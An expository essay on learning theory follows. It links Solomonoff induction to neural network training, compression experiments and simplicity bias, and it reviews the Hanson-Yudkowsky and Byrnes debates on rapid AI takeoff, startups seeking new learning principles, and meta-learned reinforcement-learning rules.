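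But the theory would still exist if an AI found it, so this doubt is about who should look for it, not whether it can be found. Simon and colleagues also argue that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems. That seems right, but needing such a theory is no reason to expect that people could easily follow the one an AI finds.

### What the theory would give

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics, if it succeeds, will let developers spend much less on tuning, predict the effect of a dataset before training on it, and put safety work on a firmer basis. They name ten problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including whether developers can eliminate hyperparameters altogether.

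None of this would prove that the resulting learner is the best possible. The Chinchilla formula gives the best balance between parameters and data for one family of transformers, but it doesn't predict how well another kind of network would do. An engineer in 2016 with a perfect scaling law for LSTMs could have trained the best LSTM for any budget, and a transformer could still have outperformed it. The thermodynamic limit on engines, by contrast, applies even to engines that nobody has invented. A comparable limit for learning would have to cover every program that a machine can run, and Simon and colleagues aren't looking for one.

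One of their ten problems does connect with the ideal theory. Trained networks seem to be biased toward simple functions, but nobody has found a general definition of simplicity that describes this bias. It might involve the size of the weights or of the smallest circuit that computes the function. Simon and colleagues also list Kolmogorov complexity as a candidate. If that is the right measure, ordinary training shares some of the bias that Solomonoff built into his predictor.

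## From 2023: neural networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction

One reason to compare trained networks with Solomonoff's predictor is that they tend to find simple functions. Another is that developers train them to minimize log loss. Some researchers argue that lowering this loss on enough varied data pushes any sufficiently flexible predictor towards Solomonoff induction, whether or not its developers know the theory. If they are right, pretraining has been bringing networks closer to Solomonoff induction by trial and error.

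### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose half the sequences in a training set record tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the other half record tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The sequences are not labeled by coin. Before the first toss, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. After one head it is 0.82, because 90% of the sequences that begin with heads come from the first coin, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two heads it is 0.89. Forecasting the true frequencies gives the lowest average log loss, so a network that minimizes this loss must output these numbers.

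Bayes' rule gives the same numbers when each coin has a prior of ½, but nobody has to program the rule into the network. The network's forecasts change as it processes the tosses, even though its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and language models do it when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

The same reasoning works for any list of sources. If source ν supplies a share $w_\nu$ of the training sequences, the sequence x turns up with probability

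$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

which is the Bayesian mixture with the shares as prior weights. The average log loss of a predictor ρ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The entropy H(ξ) is the loss that no predictor can avoid. The other term, the gap, is the extra loss from using ρ instead of the mixture. It is zero if ρ equals the mixture and positive otherwise.

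If the sources are all the programs for a universal computer, weighted by length as in the universal prior, the mixture is Solomonoff's, and a predictor with no gap performs Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) showed how to generate training data for such a predictor. They proved that if one runs random programs under ever looser limits on time and length, the output frequencies converge on Solomonoff's probabilities. A network that matched those frequencies perfectly would reproduce his predictor. They admit that it is unrealistic to assume that a network could represent all these frequencies and that training would find the right parameters.

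Ebtekar and colleagues add that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, a finite sample of program outputs implies nothing about sequences outside it. If a network trained on such data predicts new sequences well, it must have had a useful bias before training.

Developers train language models on documents from sources whose weights nobody knows. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes an ideal learner for this situation. Solomonoff's predictor takes a single sequence, so joining the documents end to end would make their order part of the data. Young's learner starts with weights on universal computers, each with its own universal prior. Every document shifts weight towards the computers whose priors gave it a high probability, and the learner uses the new weights to predict the next document.

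If the true source of the documents starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the learner's total extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, however many documents it sees. Over a million documents, that is an average of at most 0.001 bits per document. Young also proved that on any single sequence this method is the same as Solomonoff induction on some universal computer, so one can think of training as choosing a better computer. This is an attractive answer to the complaint that the choice of computer is arbitrary, though somebody still has to choose the starting weights on the computers. The method also can't be run exactly on any machine.

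### Compression as a test

Since a better predictor is also a better compressor, researchers can test how general a model is by having it compress data unlike its training data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did this with arithmetic coding, a standard way of turning a predictor into a compressor. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

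The model did this within chunks of 2,048 bytes and without changing its parameters, so it must have learned something from text about continuing sequences in general. Size or varied training data seems to matter, because a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech.

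These figures don't count the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test file was one gigabyte. Decompressing a file requires the model, so gzip compresses far better once the model's size is included. The sender could instead supply the training program and let the recipient repeat the training, but this takes far more computation. Whether to count the model depends on the question. If both parties already have the model, it doesn't have to be sent, so its size can be left out, which is how Ebtekar and colleagues treat information within a learner's reach. But someone who wants to know whether the model has found a short description of the data has to count its parameters.

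In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to beat standard compressors even when the model itself counts toward the compressed size. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture, then compressed one gigabyte from collections the models hadn't seen. The best audio model reduced new audio to 49% of its size, including the model, compared with 54% for FLAC. The small models also beat the standard compressors on text and images, but only if they had been trained on that kind of data. Models trained on text alone did poorly on images and audio. So a small network can learn the statistics of several kinds of data, but minimizing log loss doesn't automatically produce the broad transfer seen in Chinchilla.

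### Training on the output of programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared networks directly with an ideal predictor, which neither compression experiment did. They generated sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, gives the exact Bayesian forecast. After training, the largest transformer matched this forecast, and the largest LSTM came very close. This is good evidence for the log-loss argument, because ordinary training led two different architectures to nearly the same forecasts as an exact average over a huge number of trees.

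They next trained networks on the output of random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts, so they used an upper limit on his predictor's loss. This limit was the number of bits needed to specify the program that had produced each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. The result isn't trivial, because the networks never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, because a shorter program may print the same sequence. A network can therefore beat it without being close to the ideal.

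Training on random programs raised the transformers' accuracy only slightly on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Young attributes this to the way the networks encoded positions, which may be easy to fix. But Solomonoff's predictor normally improves with a longer record, so getting worse with one is a basic failure in an approximation of it.

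Most random programs also print nothing interesting. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to find better ones automatically. They trained two transformers from scratch. The generator writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the learner predicts what the programs print. They measured how the learner's parameters had moved since the halfway point of training so far, and rewarded the generator for programs whose output would push them along the same line. Output that the learner has mastered hardly moves the parameters, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty instead would favor programs that print random bytes, which are as hard as possible to predict and teach the learner nothing.

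The learner never trained on natural data, but its loss on such data fell smoothly as computation C increased. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curve $L(C)=E+AC^{-b}$, where a larger b means loss approaches its floor E faster. The table compares their exponents with published ones for models trained directly on natural data.

| Kind of data | Exponent b from self-play | Exponent b from natural data |
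|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066 or 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio | 0.141 or 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

For web text, ten times the computation removes about 25% of the loss above the floor with self-play, compared with 10% to 20% for training on text. This comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, because its floor is higher. A model can't learn who won an election or how to spell "Wednesday" by running programs, and Cowsik and colleagues accept that such facts have to come from the world. The exponents also look fragile, since the two figures for photographs come from the same images with their bytes in a different order, and the two for audio come from different ways of storing the sound.

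The learner improved much more slowly when its programs came from a fixed universal prior, which draws programs at random but favours short ones, as in Solomonoff's theory. In 164 million random programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no geometric ones and no Fibonacci numbers. The trained generator produced a geometric sequence by round 256 and the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds for either. A learner with unlimited computation can consider every program and use Bayes' rule to give the good ones more weight. The theory doesn't say how a real learner should find them. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward by trying several on small models.

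Self-play also taught the learner to learn from examples. Given enough examples in its input, it reversed new strings with almost perfect accuracy. When adding two numbers, it got the four lower binary digits right after about four examples and the four higher ones after about eight. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability. Starting from a self-play model also reduced the natural data needed later. A network learning from audio recordings converged after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million. However, this comparison leaves out the self-play training itself, and much of the advantage in loss had disappeared by the end.

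All of these experiments used models with fewer than 25 million parameters. Self-play did better than a hand-designed source of grammatical structure on images, music and speech, but worse on text and code. The experiments therefore show that some of what networks learn from data is general structure that computation alone can supply. It is unknown how much of a frontier model's ability comes from such structure.

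### The bias of an untrained network

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured how strongly networks favour simple functions before any training. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned one yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They set a network's parameters at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times.

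Some simple functions came up again and again, whereas if every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. To measure complexity, the researchers listed a function's 128 outputs in order and estimated how well the list compresses. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as it does under the universal prior.

The exponential fall in probability matters because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. There are about 2⁵⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 50, so a learner that gives them all the same probability will almost always pick a complex one. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the fall in probability cancels the growth in number, and the network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 50 as one of complexity 100.

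Mingard and colleagues then tested whether the bias mattered by weakening it. They started one type of network with larger random parameters, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data. The network with the stronger bias did much better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

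The network with the weaker bias still overfitted, even though the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. A learner apparently needs not just a preference for simplicity but one close to that of Solomonoff's prior, which halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length. This is the most striking link between ordinary networks and the ideal theory, though it comes from a very small problem.

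Another limit is that the complexity measure detects repetition but would rate the binary digits of pi as complex, even though a short program prints them. The experiment therefore shows a bias only towards functions with repetitive outputs. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, so this is a step towards showing a bias towards short programs. Whether the bias covers all short programs, and how it affects practical training methods, is still open.

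### When a small average error hides a large one

The log-loss argument leads to Solomonoff induction only if the gap is zero, and a real network always has some gap. Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the part of the guarantee that still holds when the gap isn't zero.

Let η be the gap in bits over the whole sequence, averaged over all environments according to their prior weights. Take an environment μ with weight $w_\mu$, and let S be the predictor's total squared error there, added up over both possible symbols at every step. For the exact mixture, S is at most $\ln 2 \times \log_2(1/w_\mu)$. For a predictor with gap η, Li and Teng proved that

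$$S\le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

with the constant rounded up. The new term has the prior weight itself in the denominator, without a logarithm. Suppose that the gap is only 0.01 bits and the environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The exact predictor's error is at most about 14. For the approximate one, η/w is 0.01 × 2²⁰, or about 10,500, and the bound is about 11,600.

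It is easy to build a predictor that fails on this scale. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives its opening symbols a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The predictor copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere except after that opening, where it gives each symbol a probability of ½ for the next 10,485 steps. This adds at most one bit of loss per step, and only about one training sequence in a million begins that way, so the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits. In the rare environment, however, every sequence begins that way, so the predictor always makes those 10,485 uninformed forecasts, and its squared error is at least 5,242.

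On average over all environments, the extra squared error is at most η × ln 2, or about 0.007, so a developer who looks only at average loss could miss the failure. The theorem doesn't prove that real networks have failures like this, since the example was designed to produce one. But training does very little to correct an error that would occur once in a million sequences.

Assuming a gap of 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is also extremely optimistic. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4's loss per token was about 0.15 higher than a later model's. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-4 was at least 0.2 bits per token worse than the best possible predictor, or more than 200 bits worse over 1,000 tokens. With a gap that large, the bound guarantees nothing useful in rare environments.

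The choice of universal computer also matters more for approximate predictors than for exact ones. Suppose two computers never disagree about the length of a program by more than 10 bits. For an exact predictor, switching between them adds an amount of order 10 to the bound on average error. For a predictor with a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound can grow by an amount of order 4¹⁰ × 0.01, or about 10,000. The defence that the choice of computer only changes a constant is therefore weaker for a trained network than for the exact theory.

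As a remedy, Li and Teng suggest that developers add more training data from families of tasks they know are important but rare. Suppose that one such family makes up 1% of the new mixture and the network again gets within 0.01 bits of the best average loss. The network's squared error, averaged over the family, is then at most about 9 above that of the ideal predictor for the family. This gives some theoretical support to developers' existing use of targeted and synthetic data. The remedy doesn't help with tasks that nobody thought to include, and because the bound is on an average, the network can still do badly on individual tasks within the family.

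### What perplexity measures

People often report log loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measured in natural logarithms. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48, and the later model's loss of 0.76 to a perplexity of 2.14. The later model is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 2.14 equally likely options.

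METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

These figures show that OpenAI's gap on this code has shrunk, but not how much of it remains, because they give only the sum of the gap and the unavoidable loss. If the unavoidable loss is 0.70 per token, the gap has fallen from 0.21 to 0.06 since GPT-4, and little improvement is left to make. If it is 0.30, the gap has fallen only from 0.61 to 0.46. The acceleration weakly suggests that a good deal of the gap remained at the start of 2026, since progress normally slows as the loss nears its minimum.

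OpenAI has suggested using perplexity to set agreed limits on how capable AI may become. Kaplan objected in December that this measure leaves out the reinforcement-learning stage, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Another problem, which follows from Li and Teng's theorem, is that two models with the same average loss may fail in very different rare situations. Perplexity still seems a good way to follow the progress of pretraining, but it is a much weaker measure of what a finished system can do or be trusted with.

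These results are fairly good evidence that heuristic methods have moved towards the ideal in average prediction. Networks reproduce the exact Bayesian answer where researchers can calculate it, small ones have roughly the right bias before training, and large ones can predict kinds of data they weren't designed for. The evidence is much thinner for frontier models, because nobody can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts for ordinary text. By Sterkenburg's argument, approximating Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer also isn't enough. A network would have to agree closely with Solomonoff induction on hard, unfamiliar sequences, with the computer fixed in advance, and no experiment has yet shown that at scale.

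### Planning, computation and continual learning

Even a perfect predictor would be only one of AIXI's two parts. It would forecast what follows each action, but it would have no goal by which to choose between actions. A model trained on people's writing can produce a plan by predicting what a person would write next, but that plan need not be better than those in its training data. Developers currently use reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to address this, but the log-loss argument gives no guarantee for either method.

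Longer reasoning also gives the network more time to compute. A program may need 1,000 sequential steps to print its next symbol, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to predict it. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that transformers can sometimes take shortcuts. For simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Other programs may have no such shortcut, and writing out a chain of thought lets the network carry intermediate results from one token to the next.

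Solomonoff's predictor keeps learning from every symbol and forgets nothing, but a deployed language model usually has frozen parameters and learns only from its context, the text it can process at one time. Developers can train it further, but this may damage what it learned before. A common remedy is to mix old data with the new. Li and Teng show that if half of the mixture is old and the network comes close enough to the best average loss, its average error on both old and new tasks stays low. This requires keeping a representative sample of the old data and training on it again, and the guarantee covers only sequences no longer than those in training. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem and suggest combining pretrained predictors with continual learning, meaning further learning as new observations arrive.

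## The route to superintelligence: one discovery or many improvements

Present models lack several abilities, including continual learning and reliable planning over long periods. One discovery about learning might supply all of them, or engineers might have to add them one at a time. Whoever made such a discovery could pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps very quickly, whereas progress through thousands of small improvements should be steadier and more widely shared.

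### Hanson and Yudkowsky on insights and tools

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether superintelligence would come from one discovery or many improvements on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated the question again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the website LessWrong. "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming ability.

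The book of the debate, by Hanson and Yudkowsky, begins with Hanson's parable about a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve other tools, some of which help improve the first ones. It plans to keep its best tools to itself and improve them in secret until it can take over the world. Hanson expected a sensible investor to be very doubtful. Tools do improve one another, but such bursts usually run out, and a firm that relies on its own tools loses the benefit of everybody else's. He thought people who expected a small team's self-improving AI to overtake the world were making much the same pitch.

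Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because intelligence produces all the other tools. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only several million years ago. A human brain has much the same plan as a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large, yet humans have been to the Moon. So a modest number of design changes seem to have made an enormous difference. An AI that could improve its own design might make a similar advance in far less time, and then make another.

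Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, as an analogy for how one improvement to an AI could lead to others. Suppose that each improvement makes k further improvements possible, on average. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 10 in total, counting itself. If k is 0.99, it leads to 100. If k stays above 1, the chain never ends. A small change in k can therefore turn a chain that dies out into one that grows explosively, so a long period of slow progress is weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

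Hanson doubts that intelligence has a few deep secrets of this kind. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most of the value in tools comes from fairly specific ones, and that intelligence is probably no exception. In his view, organisms and industries improve through many small improvements, although academics often reduce their subjects to simple essences. He also thinks that people's capacity for language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain rather than a new architecture, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need thousands of good modules. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

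Hanson doubts that a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale will find one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pull ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Whether this is plausible depends largely on how big a single innovation can be. Suppose superintelligence requires a thousandfold gain in efficiency. A team that gets the whole gain from one idea would be 1,000 times as efficient as its rivals. If the gain instead takes 1,000 equal ideas, each adds about 0.7%, and a team that is ten ideas ahead leads by about 7%. Rivals can also copy or buy many of those ideas. Yudkowsky therefore worried that one AI could gain decisive power, whereas Hanson expected many organizations to share the gains as the whole economy sped up.

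The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either Yudkowsky or Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of both men's predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand, and that Hanson had partly conceded this by 2011. Knowledge did turn out to matter a great deal, as Hanson expected, but language models acquired it from text by a general method. In Hanson's favor, the leading models were built by large companies with huge computing budgets, and several of these companies have stayed fairly close in capability.

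In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson wrote that recent systems had not made a foom look more likely, but he granted that they suggested architecture has a substantial influence. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM supports that second point. The evidence against Yudkowsky is also limited, because his prediction was mainly about AI that can redesign itself, and such systems are only beginning to appear.

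### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns in order to make future AI safer, expects something close to Yudkowsky's scenario but doesn't think it requires self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. In his view, the industry is making up for the missing core with vast amounts of computation and engineering.

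The main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in the genome, and it hardly changed while people invented farming, science and computers, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have many theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do what the cortex does. So there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered.

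Byrnes's forecasts from this are extreme:

- Training an AI of this kind to human level would take about a thousandth of the computation used for a leading language model in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so this would be about 2 × 10²², which Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could manage in some months.
- Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years for the same step.
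- That step would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.
- The discovery itself is probably 5 to 25 years away, though Byrnes says that nobody knows.

The second forecast depends on a contrast with language models. They became useful early by imitating people's writing, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take them far beyond existing human knowledge. An AI that learned more like a brain would have to start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would come before anyone noticed the AI, and if it reached human level this way, it could probably keep improving.

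Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a method with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing it took many years of research. He argued that the first versions of a new method would be inefficient, so they would work on a large cluster well before they could run on a gaming card. Developers would also combine the method with imitation and existing language models to get results sooner. All of this would make the transition more gradual.

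Greenblatt also used Go to estimate how quickly an AI passes through the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best player, with less than a threefold increase in total computation. But comparing points within one run can exaggerate the speed, and Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, Greenblatt estimated slower progress, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation near the top of the human range. If that rate held over the whole range from skilled to strongly superhuman, about 5.5 standard deviations, the improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the computation.

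Another reply points out that evolution found the brain's algorithm through small steps, each of which had to be useful. The algorithm might therefore consist of about 20 separate innovations, and an AI with half of them might be useful but slow or expensive. Byrnes answers that such an AI would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would attract no attention until it was nearly finished. Engineers also needn't follow evolution's route. A third reader remarked that the steam engine developed through many cruder engines, but someone copying a modern one part by part may find that it doesn't run until the last part is in.

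The cortex is good evidence that a learning algorithm can use data better than present ones do, but much weaker evidence that such an algorithm is simple. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each, which leaves room for many separate tricks. Engineers may also have most of the algorithm already. On the LessWrong page for *Foom and Doom 1*, a reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack equivalents of the structures beneath it. If so, the next step would be to add to present systems rather than replace them.

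Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a simple idea can escape many clever people. It carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproved in 2025. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Byrnes had predicted that language models would remain research aids, in the same class as search engines, and would not become autonomous researchers that might find the next method themselves. The proof makes that prediction look doubtful, though it doesn't refute the idea of a missing core.

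### The companies looking for a new principle

Since 2024, several well-known researchers have founded companies on the premise that current methods lack something basic. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* lists Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Jerry Tworek's Core Automation and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. The founders don't all think the same thing is missing.

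Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to research, this time with very large computers. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling. He argued that models generalize much worse than people, and noted that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice. He compared a model that excels at programming contests to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours, and said people would expect a student who did well after only 100 hours to have a better career. Sutskever said he had ideas about the principle behind human generalization but wouldn't discuss them, so nobody outside his current company can judge them.

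Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia Capital, which invested in Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation of people. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. EQT Ventures, another investor, is more explicit about the search for a theory. In *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, it compares the project to Darwin's "law for life" and hopes for a similar law for intelligence that would both explain it and help people build it.

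Such a law would have to guide design as well as explain learning, whereas Darwin's theory was only explanatory. AlphaZero is good evidence that a system can surpass people without copying them, but it had the exact rules of each game, a clear winner and the ability to practice very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Clinical trials can't be run anywhere near that fast, and a learner without human text would have to rediscover from experience much of what people have already written down. Silver and Rich Sutton argued in 2025 that agents should learn world models, which let them predict the consequences of their actions before they try them. This would reduce the need for real trials, but the agent would still need data to learn the model.

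Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, starts from the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, this is the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 1,000 tosses, then 10% of the time for the next 1,000, and so on. A learner can store only one number, its forecast of the probability of heads. If that number must stay fixed, the best choice is 0.5, and the learner loses one bit per toss. If the learner can update the number, it loses about 0.47 bits per toss once it has caught up with each change. A learner with more memory could store both forecasts and the schedule, and would have nothing left to learn. Sutton and Javed think no real agent will ever have so much memory that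 it has nothing left to learn.

This differs from Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories, in which the learner has room for every hypothesis, including the true one. It is a strong argument for continual learning but a weaker one against pretraining, since a pretrained model could also keep learning. Sutton and Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake", but an agent may still learn useful things about the rest of the world from a simulator that leaves most of it out, as DeepMind's and OpenAI's results with generated tasks suggest.

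They also say that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old knowledge, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published an experiment in which a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. With continual backprop, which regularly resets a small share of the least useful neurons to random values, the network kept its ability to learn. The experiment measured how well the network learned new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones, so the claim of a cure for forgetting goes beyond this evidence. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly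 the power of a human brain.

### The dispute over generality

All these companies assume that there is such a thing as a general learner. LeCun has long objected that human intelligence isn't general at all, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in public. LeCun answered with a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a rule for answering a yes-or-no question about what the eye sees is a function of a million bits, and there are

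$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}$$

such functions. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections. At 32 bits each, they take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so all possible settings of the brain can represent at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ functions. That is practically none of them.

Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But the brain's architecture, and perhaps that of large AI models, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis noted that people invented chess, and much of modern science and technology, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

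The calculation is right, but nearly all the functions it counts are patternless, so people lose nothing by being unable to represent them. LeCun himself has said that the disagreement is largely about words. The route to superintelligence depends on whether one system can do well on the problems people care about, or whether a collection of specialists would do better with the same resources.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that AI should specialize. They think human-level generality is a poor target because people are themselves specialized, and because a system with limited capacity does each task better if it doesn't have to do all of them. They propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed people at any important task and fill in skills that people lack.

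The compression experiments give some support for this, since small networks beat standard compressors only on the kinds of data they had trained on. But Chinchilla, which was far larger, did well on images and sound after training mainly on text, so the advantage of specializing may shrink as systems grow. The proposal also requires a very general way of learning, because the system must be able to learn to surpass people at any important task, even if each of its finished skills is narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues give a good argument against judging AI by how many things it can already do, but it is a weaker argument against a common principle of learning.

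### When a machine finds the better learner

Engineers may not need to choose between searching for a theory and adding improvements by hand. A heuristic system might find a better learning algorithm by trial and error, much as evolution produced the cortex, and people might be able to use that algorithm before anyone could explain it.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues did this for the rule by which an agent learns from reward. People normally write that rule, but here a second network, the meta-network, supplied it. The meta-network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

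Let θ be the agent's parameters, η the meta-network's, and L the distance from the targets. The agent takes steps of size α, and the researchers improve η by calculating how it affects the agent's later reward J:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta),\qquad \nabla_\eta J=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')$$

The first equation describes ordinary learning. The second measures how a small change to the learning rule would have changed the agent it produced, and whether that agent would have received more reward. In practice, the calculation runs through a series of learning steps in many agents at once. Some of the agents' predictions had no assigned meaning, so the meta-network could determine what the agents should predict. The agents learned to use some of these predictions to anticipate large rewards and changes in their own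 behaviour.

The researchers developed one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Its typical score was about 13.9 times the human benchmark, higher than that of any published rule on those games, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. Disco57 also did well on games not used to develop it. Its score in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, would have placed third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 contest, although it lacked the special knowledge of the game that the leading entries used. Rules improved when the search included more games and harder ones.

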